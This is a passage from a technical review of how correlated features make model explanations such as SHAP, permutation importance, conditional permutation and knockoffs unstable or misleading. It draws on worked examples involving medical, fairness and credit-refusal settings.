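Z tests whether the average gap between two features differs from zero, but a nonzero average gap doesn't mean that single models agree on the order. As the number of models M increases, Z grows with √M while the flip rate stays the same. Suppose the gap is 0.15 times the noise, so that 44% of models reverse the average order. Z would be about 0.3 with five models but 2.1 with 200, and the pair would pass as stable. Caraker and colleagues state that a Z of 1.96 or more implies a flip rate of at most about 2.5%, but their own formula requires a Z of at least 1.96·√M for that, which is 4.4 for five models and 9.8 for 25. The usual cutoff of 1.96 is also too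 low for five models, because two equally important features would appear to differ about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The test is still useful for finding pairs to look at more closely. On breast-cancer data, Z and the flip rate had a correlation of −0.89. Part of this correlation arises because both are calculated from the same scores, and random numbers gave −0.56.

### How often do rankings change?

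Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values on a fixed set of cases, then examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They counted a pair as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair was unstable.

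They describe this result as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. An unstable pair could be anywhere in the ranking, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The survey also gives no comparable figure for uncorrelated pairs, so we can't tell how much of the instability is due to correlation.

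They call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose true reversal rate is near the 10% threshold. But chance can also push pairs over the threshold. They calculate that a pair that only 5% of models reverse has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. With twenty such pairs, the chance of counting at least one as unstable would be 79% if the pairs were independent.

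The breast-cancer data allow a closer look. They contain 569 cases and 30 features, many of which measure the size or shape of cell nuclei. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models and found these flip rates:

| Pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
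| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The flip rate depends on how similar the features' average scores are as well as on their correlation, so the most correlated pairs were not the least stable. Worst perimeter and worst area had similar average scores, at 0.940 and 0.901. By contrast, in a dataset of 32,581 LendingClub loans, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age had about three times the importance. This pair and the other two correlated pairs in the data were all stable.

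A model can be retrained in several ways. The 50 breast-cancer models used different splits into training and test cases, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. When only the random seed changed, 102 did. With XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns switched off, every seed gave the same ranking. Fixing the seed would also make a ranking reproducible, but no more likely to hold on new data.

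Stability also depends on the importance score. On the same data, 41% of feature pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. Rankings from neural networks were less stable than those from boosted trees. The features worst perimeter and worst area changed order in 40% of comparisons between networks, but never when Caraker and colleagues kept one network and repeated only the SHAP sampling.

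Balfaqih and Arief (2026) found a similar contrast in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They predicted whether shipments of medical supplies would travel by air, and compared the five most important features across 20 training runs. The average overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but 0.38 for one neural network, which corresponds to fewer than three shared features out of five.

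Other results look much more stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average rank correlations between runs of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks on data from elite leagues. But a correlation over the whole ranking is a poor measure of whether the same feature stays on top. With 30 features, swapping the top two lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.9996. Noise among unimportant features can also lower the correlation even when the top features are stable. In Balfaqih and Arief's data, logistic regression had the most stable ranking of all 47 features, but the tree models had the most stable top five.

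Caraker and colleagues also studied DistilBERT, a small language model, using the average attention a word receives as its importance. Attention weights determine how much each word, or piece of a word, draws on the others. They made ten versions of the model by adding random noise to these weights. Among 59 pairs of neighbouring words, 88% had flip rates above 10%. This is weak evidence about retraining, because adding noise is not training, and they do not report whether the altered models were still accurate. When they instead trained the model five times to classify film reviews, 14.5% of pairs were unstable. With only five models, a pair counts as unstable even if just one model orders it differently from the rest. They call the results preliminary and note that attention weights are not SHAP values.

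### How different do two features have to be?

Few real features have exactly equal effects, so it matters how large a difference is needed for a stable order. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models on artificial data in which the effects of X1 and X2 averaged 1 but differed by a chosen amount. They report two sets of flip rates for ρ = 0.9:

| Difference between effects | First set | Second set |
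|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.9% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

At a difference of 0.2, where the effects are 1.1 and 0.9, the ranking is close to random in the first set and perfectly stable in the second. Caraker and colleagues do not explain the disagreement. They use the first set to say that a difference of about 0.9 is needed for a stable ranking and the second to say that instability disappears abruptly at 0.2, so the threshold is unsettled.

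There may be no single threshold, because the amount of data also matters. Suppose an analyst repeatedly draws a new sample and ranks X1 and X2 by their least-squares weights, whose true difference is 0.2. With 100 cases per sample, the gap between the estimated weights has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the two features are in the wrong order in 33% of samples. With 2,000 cases, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the order is wrong in only 2% of samples.

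### Are explanations of single predictions less stable?

Caraker and colleagues argue that local attributions are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. A global SHAP score is the average size of the local values, and averaging tends to cancel out fluctuations. Across retrained models, the variance of the global score therefore cannot exceed the average variance of the sizes of the local values. This requires the cases to be chosen independently of the model, as when every model explains the same test cases. The condition fails if each training run uses its own test set, as in their main breast-cancer experiment.

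The result is about variances, and the paper extends it to flip rates by assuming that averaging reduces the noise but leaves the gap between the features unchanged. This assumption can be wrong because the gap varies from case to case. Suppose retraining is equally likely to give X1 and X2 weights of 1.2 and 0.8 or of 0.8 and 1.2. The global ranking differs between the two models. But at (1, 0.2), the marginal values are 1.2 and 0.16 in one model and 0.8 and 0.24 in the other, so X1 has the larger value in both. With ρ = 0.9, the feature with the larger local value differs between the two models in only 49% of cases. The global order therefore differs between two training runs half the time, but the order in a given case differs only a quarter of the time on average.

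Local rankings can still be much less stable in real data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on newsgroup posts, with 1,000 words as features. Only two pairs of words had global flip rates above 10%, but the most important word was unstable in 60% of the posts. Most of the words were weakly correlated, so correlation probably explains little of this instability. *Local MDI+* (2025) also reports that the top features for the same case change when random forests are retrained, and that the number of different features depends on the importance method.

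For single predictions, some of the variation in the top feature can come from estimating the SHAP values rather than from retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that, for a neural network trained on one credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between SHAP runs with randomly sampled background cases. On two other datasets, the most common top feature came first in 96 to 97% of runs. To measure the effect of retraining, an analyst therefore first needs to repeat the SHAP calculation on one fixed model.

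### A different ranking for a different model

A new ranking after retraining may correctly describe the new model. Caraker and colleagues accept that a ranking from a single model "is not wrong", but they write that it cannot be replicated. Their theorem does not apply when the goal is to explain only the model in use.

Balfaqih and Arief tested whether the models in their study used the features that SHAP ranked highest. Replacing the top five features with their averages changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. They conclude that the explanations differed because the models themselves differed. The test supports this for the top features as a group, but it doesn't show that their order within the group is right, since most of the 47 features hardly mattered and replacing a random set would usually have little effect.

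*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* takes the opposite position, that explanations should stay consistent after retraining if the model's predictions change only a little. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this. B and its mirror image have the same error, but their predictions typically differ by 0.85, almost as much as the noise in the outcome. At ρ = 0.999 the typical difference would be less than 0.1, and the condition would roughly hold. But changing X1 alone would still change B's prediction and leave the mirror image's unchanged, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about how at least one of the models responds to its inputs.

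*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that even when a tree-based model and a linear model give someone the same classification, that person may need to change different things under each model to get a different result. The two models' explanations should then differ as well. But if equally accurate models reverse each other's rankings, neither ranking is much help to someone who wants to know which feature carries information about the outcome.

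## What mistakes follow from taking the dominant feature as the explanation?

People use importance charts to decide which low-ranked features to stop measuring, to look for causes among the high-ranked ones, to check whether an attribute such as sex appears, or to tell a customer why an automated system refused a loan. Even a correct score may measure something narrower than what they want to know.

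### Low scores and discarded features

Model B gives X2 a score of zero because B does not use it. An analyst might mistakenly conclude that X2 carries no information, although X2 alone accounts for 95% of the predictable variance. If X1 and X2 were blood tests and X1 became unavailable, a model trained on X2 alone would predict as well as B.

*Machine learning analysis of pregnancy data enables early identification* describes a medical team's model that predicts autism in newborns from data collected during pregnancy. The team chose XGBoost partly because they believed boosting gives all the importance to one of several correlated features. They recognized that this feature might be less biologically relevant than the others, so they checked which other features in the model were highly correlated with each biomarker they found. Boosted trees usually divide credit less unevenly than the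 team assumed. The check is useful either way, though it can't find correlates that weren't among the model's inputs.

Doctors use short gene lists to estimate whether a breast tumour is likely to spread, but these lists can leave out many genes that are just as useful. *Cell cycle correlated genes dictate the prognostic power* cites a comparison of five such lists on the same data, in which four predicted about equally well despite having almost no genes in common. This may be because the lists use different genes to measure the same biological process. A researcher who took one list as complete would have dismissed nearly every gene on the other three.

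*Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, 2004) gives three reasons why a list of genes ranked by their correlation with survival depends so heavily on which patients are studied. Many genes are correlated with survival, their correlations differ little, and those correlations vary strongly between groups of patients. For example, if two unrelated genes had true correlations of 0.35 and 0.25 with survival, the weaker one would rank higher in more than one in five studies of 100 patients. With hundreds of such genes, chance largely determines which ones reach the top of the list.

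Keeping only the top features can also harm a model in ways that its overall accuracy doesn't show. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to recognize attacks on a computer network from SHAP's three top-ranked features. It classified 99.8% of connections correctly, but over 99% of the connections were attacks. Of the 635 harmless ones, it flagged 131, or 21%, as attacks. The same type of network with all 77 features flagged only about 1% of the harmless connections, so the other features carried information that the top three lacked.

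Subasi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing every feature that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another. This removed 30 of the 77 features in these data and 15 of the 91 in a second dataset, from a 5G test network. The lists of top features changed for decision trees on both datasets and for neural networks on the first. On the 5G data, none of the neural network's top features was among those removed.

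They conclude that correlation is a further source of inconsistent explanations, but the test is weak evidence for this. A removed feature can't appear in the new list, so some changes to the list were inevitable. On the first dataset, the lists already differed between training runs with different random seeds. The rule also removes both members of a correlated pair, although keeping one would preserve most of their shared information. Applied to X1 and X2 at ρ = 0.95, it would leave the model with no features.

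### High scores for features unrelated to the outcome

A feature can also get a high score without having any relationship with the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal S mixed with the heartbeat N, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat:

X1 = S + N, X2 = N, Y = S.

S and N are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best model is f = X1 − X2, which equals S and makes no errors. It needs X2, even though X2 has zero correlation with the outcome and predicts nothing by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it lets the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

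In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues use this example to warn against reading a model's weights as a map of the brain. The two weights are equally large, but only the first sensor picks up the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Other scores have the same problem. For a linear model, permutation importance is 2b² times the feature's variance, which gives 4 for X1 and 2 for X2. Without X2, the best prediction is X1/2. Its error is (S − N)/2, which has variance 0.5, so X2's LOCO score is 0.5. Knowing X2 alone leaves the expected output at 0, but if X1 is known, revealing X2 changes the expected output from x1/2 to x1 − x2. X2's conditional Shapley value is half of that change.

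| Score | X1, heartbeat variance 1 | X2, heartbeat variance 1 | X1, heartbeat variance 9 | X2, heartbeat variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with the outcome | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average size of marginal Shapley value | 1.13 | 0.80 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| Average size of conditional Shapley value | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

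The stronger the heartbeat, the closer the two features' scores become. There is a simple rule behind this for permutation importance. In a least-squares model, the errors are uncorrelated with every feature. If the outcome is also uncorrelated with X2, then the prediction must be too, so

b1·cov(X1, X2) + b2·var(X2) = 0.

Solving for b2 shows that X2's permutation importance is ρ² times X1's, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At ρ = 0.9, the suppressor X2 scores 81% as high as X1, the feature it corrects.

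In a two-feature model of this kind, a suppressor can therefore never have a higher importance than the feature it corrects, but it can rank above other useful features. Suppose the heartbeat has variance 9 and the outcome is S + X3, where X3 is an independent feature with variance 1. X3 accounts for half the variance of the outcome, but its permutation importance is only 2, while that of X2, the suppressor, is 18.

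*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar example with two classes. Permutation importance, both versions of SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score. One method that gives it zero uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the heartbeat example is 1 − 1 = 0 for X2. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single predictions from non-linear models and reports fewer false attributions on a benchmark with known answers. But the covariance measures something different from the other scores, and it gives X2 a score of 1.71 for model B, which ignores X2.

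Whether a suppressor's high score is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the outcome. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make this relationship a minimum requirement for using scores to check models, make discoveries or choose interventions. They give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to interpret a patient's reading.

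Requiring a score of zero for every feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own is too strict for some purposes. When the outcome is whether two coin tosses differ, for instance, both coins would have to score zero, even though together they determine the outcome. A high score for a suppressor correctly indicates that the model needs the feature to predict well, but it does not show that the feature is related to the outcome on its own.

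### Tests against a known equation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino compared feature rankings with the coefficients of the equation that had generated their data. By that standard, the suppressor above, X2, is important, because the outcome equals X1 − X2 and both coefficients have the same size. A high score for X2 would therefore be correct in their test but a false positive for Haufe and colleagues.

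Cickovic and Serafino generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, which were either independent or correlated. In the correlated data, most correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, and a few were much stronger. They trained linear regressions, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence. They repeated this 500 times and measured the rank correlation between each ranking and the true order for the top ten features.

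The rank correlations were close to 1 with independent features, but with correlated features the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, at least one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

The paper concludes that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But it compares the rankings with the equation that generated the data, so the test can't separate errors in the explanations from differences between the models and the equation. A forest may rely on a feature that stands in for a correlated one, and a ranking that puts the stand-in first would then describe the forest correctly. Linear regression would be the clearest case to examine. With 50,000 rows and noise of variance 1, the estimated gap between two features' weights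 would typically be off by only 0.02, even if the features were correlated at ρ = 0.9. A correct ranking for that model should therefore be close to the true order, unless some coefficients were nearly tied or the features had very different spreads.

The results still matter to anyone who uses a feature ranking to learn about the data, because an error in the ranking can mislead them whether it comes from the model or the explanation method.

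### High scores as causes

Ragodos and colleagues give examples of business papers that turned SHAP values into advice. One used them to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer. Another used them to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and recommended that managers plan their services accordingly. The advice may be good, but SHAP values can't establish that changing a feature would change customers' behaviour.

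If a model predicts a disease from one of its symptoms, the symptom will get a high importance score. Treating the symptom lowers the predicted risk but may leave the disease unchanged. Haufe and colleagues (2024) apply the same objection to counterfactual explanations, which list input changes that would alter a prediction. Such a list can include a suppressor, which has no effect on the outcome.

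The sign of a SHAP value is also easy to misread. Someone whose X1 is one unit below average gets a marginal SHAP value of −1 for X1 from model A, although X1 has a positive effect on the prediction. Ragodos and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME often failed to match the true effects in simulated data, even when the features were independent and the true relationship was linear. They suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. In a linear model this recovers the model's weights, but these may differ from the true effects, as model B's weights of 1.9 and 0 do when the true effects are 1 and 1.

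Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses for other studies to test. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* likewise states that its SHAP values describe the fitted model rather than the biology and do not identify causes. The paper also compares the SHAP ranking with permutation importance, because correlated features can make SHAP unstable. The comparison can reveal disagreement between the methods, but it can't show that the model itself relies on a stand-in. For model B, marginal SHAP and permutation importance would both assign importance to X1 and none to X2.

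### Scores for protected attributes

An auditor who takes a low importance score for sex or race as evidence that a model does not discriminate can be badly wrong, as the suppressor example shows. Suppose an employer wants to predict ability S from a test that unfairly adds one point for members of one group and subtracts one for members of the other. The test result is T = S + G, where G is +1 or −1, and the two groups are equal in size and average ability.

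| Model | Permutation importance of G | Average prediction, G = +1 | Average prediction, G = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − G | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T/2 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The first model uses group membership to remove the test's bias, so its predictions are the same on average for both groups. The second is the best weighted model that uses the test alone, and it favours one group. An auditor who equated a high score with discrimination would misjudge both models. (Using a protected attribute may still be unlawful, even to correct a biased test.) The score shows whether changing the entry for G would change the model's errors, but the auditor also needs to compare the predictions for the two groups.

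*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test that uses all the explanations together. An auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from the Shapley values of the first model's predictions. If the second model does better than chance, the auditor concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. The test can detect biases that cancel out, as when one feature favours a group and another disadvantages it by the same amount.

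However, the test can also flag the model that corrects the bias. For T − G, the marginal Shapley values are T and −G, so the second model could predict the group from the explanation even though the predictions of T − G are independent of G. A positive result shows that the explanations contain information about the group. Whether the explained model is unfair depends on how it uses that information.

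Correlation also causes trouble when an auditor looks for proxies. Caraker and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a lending model in which zip code, a possible stand-in for race, is correlated with income. Zip code ranks third in importance after one training run and eighth after another, so two audits might reach opposite conclusions. Both audits could still be right about their own model, since one model may rely on zip code more than the other. The mistake would be to apply the conclusions of one model's audit to its replacement.

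### The reason given to a refused borrower

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under the regulation's official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

Caraker and colleagues give a worked illustration of a model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. After one training run, the notice gives insufficient income as the reason, and after another, excessive debt relative to income. In a second illustration, the top reason could be income in roughly half of 20 training runs and the debt ratio in the other half. But in artificial data where the two features had a higher correlation of 0.99, Caraker and colleagues found that their order changed in only 8% of cases across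 25 models.

A larger simulation examined the reasons given to individual applicants. It had 10,000 applications, with three independent features and five income features, such as salary and bonus, that were correlated at 0.7. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models produced it.

The 43.2% is the share of refused applicants whose reason differed in at least one of the 25 models, not the share about whom any two models would disagree. Two randomly chosen models would disagree about 3.5% of all refused applicants if only one model gave a different reason for each affected applicant, and about 22% if the models split as evenly as possible between two reasons. Another passage in the same paper reports that no reasons changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the 43.2%.

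The evidence from real loans is also limited. The correlated pairs in the LendingClub data kept a stable order. In a German credit dataset, the applicant's job and whether they had a telephone changed order in 40% of models, but neither was among the four most important features. Caraker and colleagues show that notices could change after retraining, but not how often they do for real borrowers.

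A changed reason does not make the original notice false, because the notice has to explain the decision the lender actually made. The choice of explanation method could cause a more direct legal problem. Suppose a lender uses model B and an applicant has x1 = −1 and x2 = −1.3. The conditional Shapley values are −0.79 for X1 and −1.11 for X2, so a notice based on them would give X2 as the main reason, although the model never used it. A notice based on the marginal values would correctly give X1.

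Even a correct reason may not tell the applicant what to change. Suppose the applicant earns $40,000 a year and pays $16,000 towards debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. A raise to $50,000 would also lower the ratio to 32%. But the marginal value for income describes a change in income with the ratio held at 40%, which would require debt payments to rise to $20,000.

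## Can conditioning on the other features, or imposing a causal order, correct the scores?

Ordinary shuffling breaks a feature's link with the other features as well as with the outcome. One remedy is to replace the feature's values only with values that are plausible given the case's other features. Another is to use causal knowledge to decide which of two correlated features gets credit for what they share. Both remedies change what the score measures, and both require information that can't be obtained from the model.

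### Shuffling among similar cases

Strobl and colleagues designed conditional permutation importance for random forests. For each tree, the calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on cases outside its training sample.
2. Choose the features to hold roughly fixed, such as all those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature under test. Collect every value at which the tree splits on one of them, and use these values to divide the whole dataset into cells.
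3. Shuffle the tested feature within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
4. Record the fall in accuracy.

The feature's score is the average fall over all trees.

Suppose the cells are so narrow that X2 is practically constant in each. Shuffling X1 then changes only the part that X2 does not predict, X1 − 0.9·X2, which has variance 1 − ρ² = 0.19. For model A, the average squared change in the prediction is twice that variance, so each feature's score falls from 2 to

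2(1 − ρ²) = 0.38.

The model no longer has to predict for cases such as X1 = 2, X2 = −2. But the score now measures only what X1 adds to X2, as LOCO does, so it approaches zero when the two features are near-copies of each other (0.04 at ρ = 0.99).

Conditioning does not remove the dominance that comes from training. With noise of variance 1, shuffling X1 within the cells raises model B's mean squared error from 1.19 to 1.91, so X1 scores 0.72, down from 7.22 under ordinary shuffling. X1 still has all the importance because B ignores X2. (The 0.72 is less than the average squared change in B's predictions, 2 × 1.9² × 0.19 = 1.37, because the change partly cancels errors that B already makes by giving too much weight to the part of X1 that X2 does not predict.)

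Some researchers want near-copies to score low. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. They accept that this does not suit every purpose. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, so lowering their scores makes sense for someone interested in unique contributions but not for someone who wants to know which features are useful predictors. The researchers also have to exclude exact copies, since two identical columns would both score zero however well they predicted the outcome.

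In practice, the cells are often wide. If a tree splits X2 only at 0, X1 and X2 remain correlated within each half of the data, and model A's score for X1 is 0.97. Splitting at the three quartiles of X2 instead lowers the score to 0.61. If the cells are too narrow, each has few cases to shuffle. With only one case per cell, shuffling changes nothing and every feature scores zero.

Wide cells may explain the most encouraging result in the original paper. In the twelve-feature simulation described earlier, X1 and X5 had coefficients of 5 and −5, but only X1 was correlated with other features. Conditional permutation scored them almost equally, which Strobl and colleagues took as a sign that the method reflects the true pattern. Under exact conditioning, however, X5 would score 50 and X1 only 6.6 for a model that had learned the equation exactly, because the other three correlated features predict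 87% of X1's variance. The scores were probably close because forests exaggerate the importance of correlated features and partial conditioning removes about the same amount. Correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored too high.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later made the threshold for conditioning an explicit setting. Changing the threshold moves the score between a "marginal" measure, like ordinary permutation importance, and a "partial" one that counts only the information unique to a feature. An analyst therefore has to decide which to measure before choosing a threshold, and different thresholds can produce different rankings from the same forest.

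The choice between ordinary and conditional permutation can affect the ranking of even moderately important features. In data on 310 short protein fragments with 104 chemical properties, the polarity at the third position ranked eleventh under ordinary permutation and seventh under conditional permutation. It moved above two properties of the eighth position that were correlated with influential features.

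### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but resembles the original as little as possible. X1 can be scored by replacing it with its knockoff and measuring the rise in error. Like conditional permutation, this method avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values.

A strong correlation between X1 and X2 limits how different X1's knockoff can be from X1. Let r be the correlation of each knockoff, K1 and K2, with its own original. Every other pair, such as K1 and X2, must have correlation ρ, so the variance of X1 − X2 + K1 − K2 is 4(1 + r − 2ρ). A variance cannot be negative, so r must be at least 2ρ − 1. Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, prove that the best knockoff has r = 0 up to ρ = 0.5 and r = 2ρ − 1 above that. At ρ = 0.9, the best knockoff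 has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature it replaces.

For model A, the knockoff score is 2(1 − r). The table compares it with the other two ways of replacing X1.

| ρ | Ordinary shuffling | Exact conditional shuffling | Knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Any replacement for X1 that fits a closely correlated X2 has to resemble X1 too. At ρ = 0.9, even exact conditional shuffling, which uses no knockoffs, produces replacements with a correlation of ρ² = 0.81 with the original. Liang and colleagues describe the correlation above ρ = 0.5 as a failure of the knockoff construction, but a better algorithm could not avoid it.

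Their simulations used Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature design, in which x1, x2 and x3 have equal coefficients and only x1 and x2 are correlated, with correlation ρ. Over 1,000 datasets per setting, ordinary permutation scores from a forest ranked x1 and x2 too high, and the error grew with ρ. Knockoff scores for a linear model ranked them correctly below ρ = 0.5 and too low above it. When x1 had no effect, the knockoff scores ranked it correctly at every correlation, while the forest's permutation scores overstated its importance from ρ = 0.5. Knockoffs were therefore good at identifying a feature that is only correlated with a useful one, but they also lowered the useful one's rank.

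"Too low" here means lower than the coefficients imply. Borgonovo and colleagues used the same design but took each feature's unique information as its correct score. They calculate that the true score of x1 falls from 0.167 at ρ = 0 to 0.033 at ρ = 0.9, which puts it below x7, a feature with half its coefficient. In the other paper, the same drop counts as an error.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

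To generate realistic replacements, an analyst needs to know how the features depend on one another. To model this dependence, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature's ranks to values on a bell curve. They then predict the feature being replaced from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the results to the original scale. The conversion keeps new values within the range of the real ones. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real data if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted features jointly follow a multivariate bell curve.

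The method was tested on 506 records of Boston house prices. In a neural network, ordinary shuffling gave the feature for access to main roads a score about four times as high as restricted shuffling did. Access to main roads and the tax rate remained the two most important features, so in this model extrapolation changed the size of the scores much more than it changed which features ranked highest.

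The effect was far larger in a linear regression with pairwise interactions. The share of land zoned for large plots had the highest score under ordinary shuffling, about 220. House prices in the data have a variance of 84, so with this feature shuffled, the model did much worse than always guessing the average price. Restricted shuffling reduced the score to 0.72, and the zoning feature no longer ranked first.

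However, a knockoff version of the method, which uses the same conversion and assumption, gave the zoning feature a score of 54. The two versions should give similar scores if the assumption holds. The 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption fails for these data or that at least one of the estimates is poor. An analyst who had run only one version would have had no warning of either problem. The random forest was much less sensitive to the choice of version.

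### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Unrealistic cases also affect single predictions in the same linear regression. One house was worth $8,800, and the model predicted $6,000. Its marginal SHAP value for the tax rate was $448,000 because the calculation included artificial houses with predicted prices as low as minus a million dollars. Conditional Shapley values avoid such houses, but they require estimating the model's expected output for every set of known features, which means 254 sets for 8 features and 16,382 for 14.

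*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tests two general approaches. One generates plausible values for the hidden features, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. The other trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Assumes that the features jointly follow a bell curve and draws hidden values from the matching formula | Misses skewed features and curved relationships |
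| Gaussian copula | Converts each feature to a bell curve first | Still assumes one form of dependence |
| Trees | For each set, groups cases by their known features and draws hidden values from the same group | Needs a new tree for every set |
| Generative neural network | Trains one network to fill in any combination of hidden features | Can need long training on real data |
| Separate regression | For each set, trains a model to predict the output from the known features | Needs a new model for every set, flexible enough to imitate the original |
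| Surrogate regression | Trains one model for all sets and tells it which features are hidden | Can need a huge training table |

In simulations with eight normally distributed features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected, because the data were generated to satisfy their assumption. Separate regression improved relative to the other methods as the correlation rose, which makes it attractive when conditioning matters most.

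On real data, the Gaussian method stayed competitive only where the features looked roughly bell-shaped. The best method was often separate regression using the same kind of model as the one being explained, such as using a forest to explain a forest that predicted wine quality. The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so these comparisons are less direct than those in the simulations.

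The methods also differ greatly in speed. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions. A flexible regression method took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 in half a second. Training a surrogate neural network took 7 to 14 hours. On census data with 14 features, other surrogate methods ran out of memory because their training table would have had 491 million rows.

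An error in the assumed dependence causes an error in the explanation. For model B at (1, 1), X2's conditional value is 0.95 times the assumed correlation. If the analyst assumes 0.7 instead of 0.9, X2's value falls from 0.855 to 0.665. If X2 depends on X1 through a symmetrical U-shaped curve, the linear correlation is zero, so the Gaussian method treats the features as independent and returns the marginal values.

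Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation the estimates need or report their uncertainty. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks already trained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) examines only a sample of the feature sets and estimates the error this adds. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas to develop statistical inference for the scores, but its theory assumes continuous features, which excludes yes-or-no ones. A margin of error for sampling does not include the error from assuming the wrong distribution.

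El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, estimate the correlations with a method that shrinks extreme values, then sample fewer sets of highly correlated features. They report values that closely match Kernel SHAP's with less random variation. But Kernel SHAP computes marginal values, which should differ from conditional values when features are strongly correlated. For model B, X2 should have a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of 0.855. Close agreement with Kernel SHAP is therefore poor evidence that a method accounts for correlation.

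Their default of filling in each hidden feature with its expected value also works only for some models. Suppose the model returns X1² and X2 is known to be 1. X1 then has an expected value of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19, so the correct expected output is 0.9² + 0.19 = 1. Filling in X1 = 0.9 gives 0.81 because it leaves out the variance.

Even when estimated perfectly, the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the outcome doesn't depend on, which is what its critics dislike. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show this with an outcome that depends on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. If credit means the share of variance explained, the irrelevant feature gets half of 0.6², or 18%. Exact conditional permutation would give it none.

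### Revealing causes first

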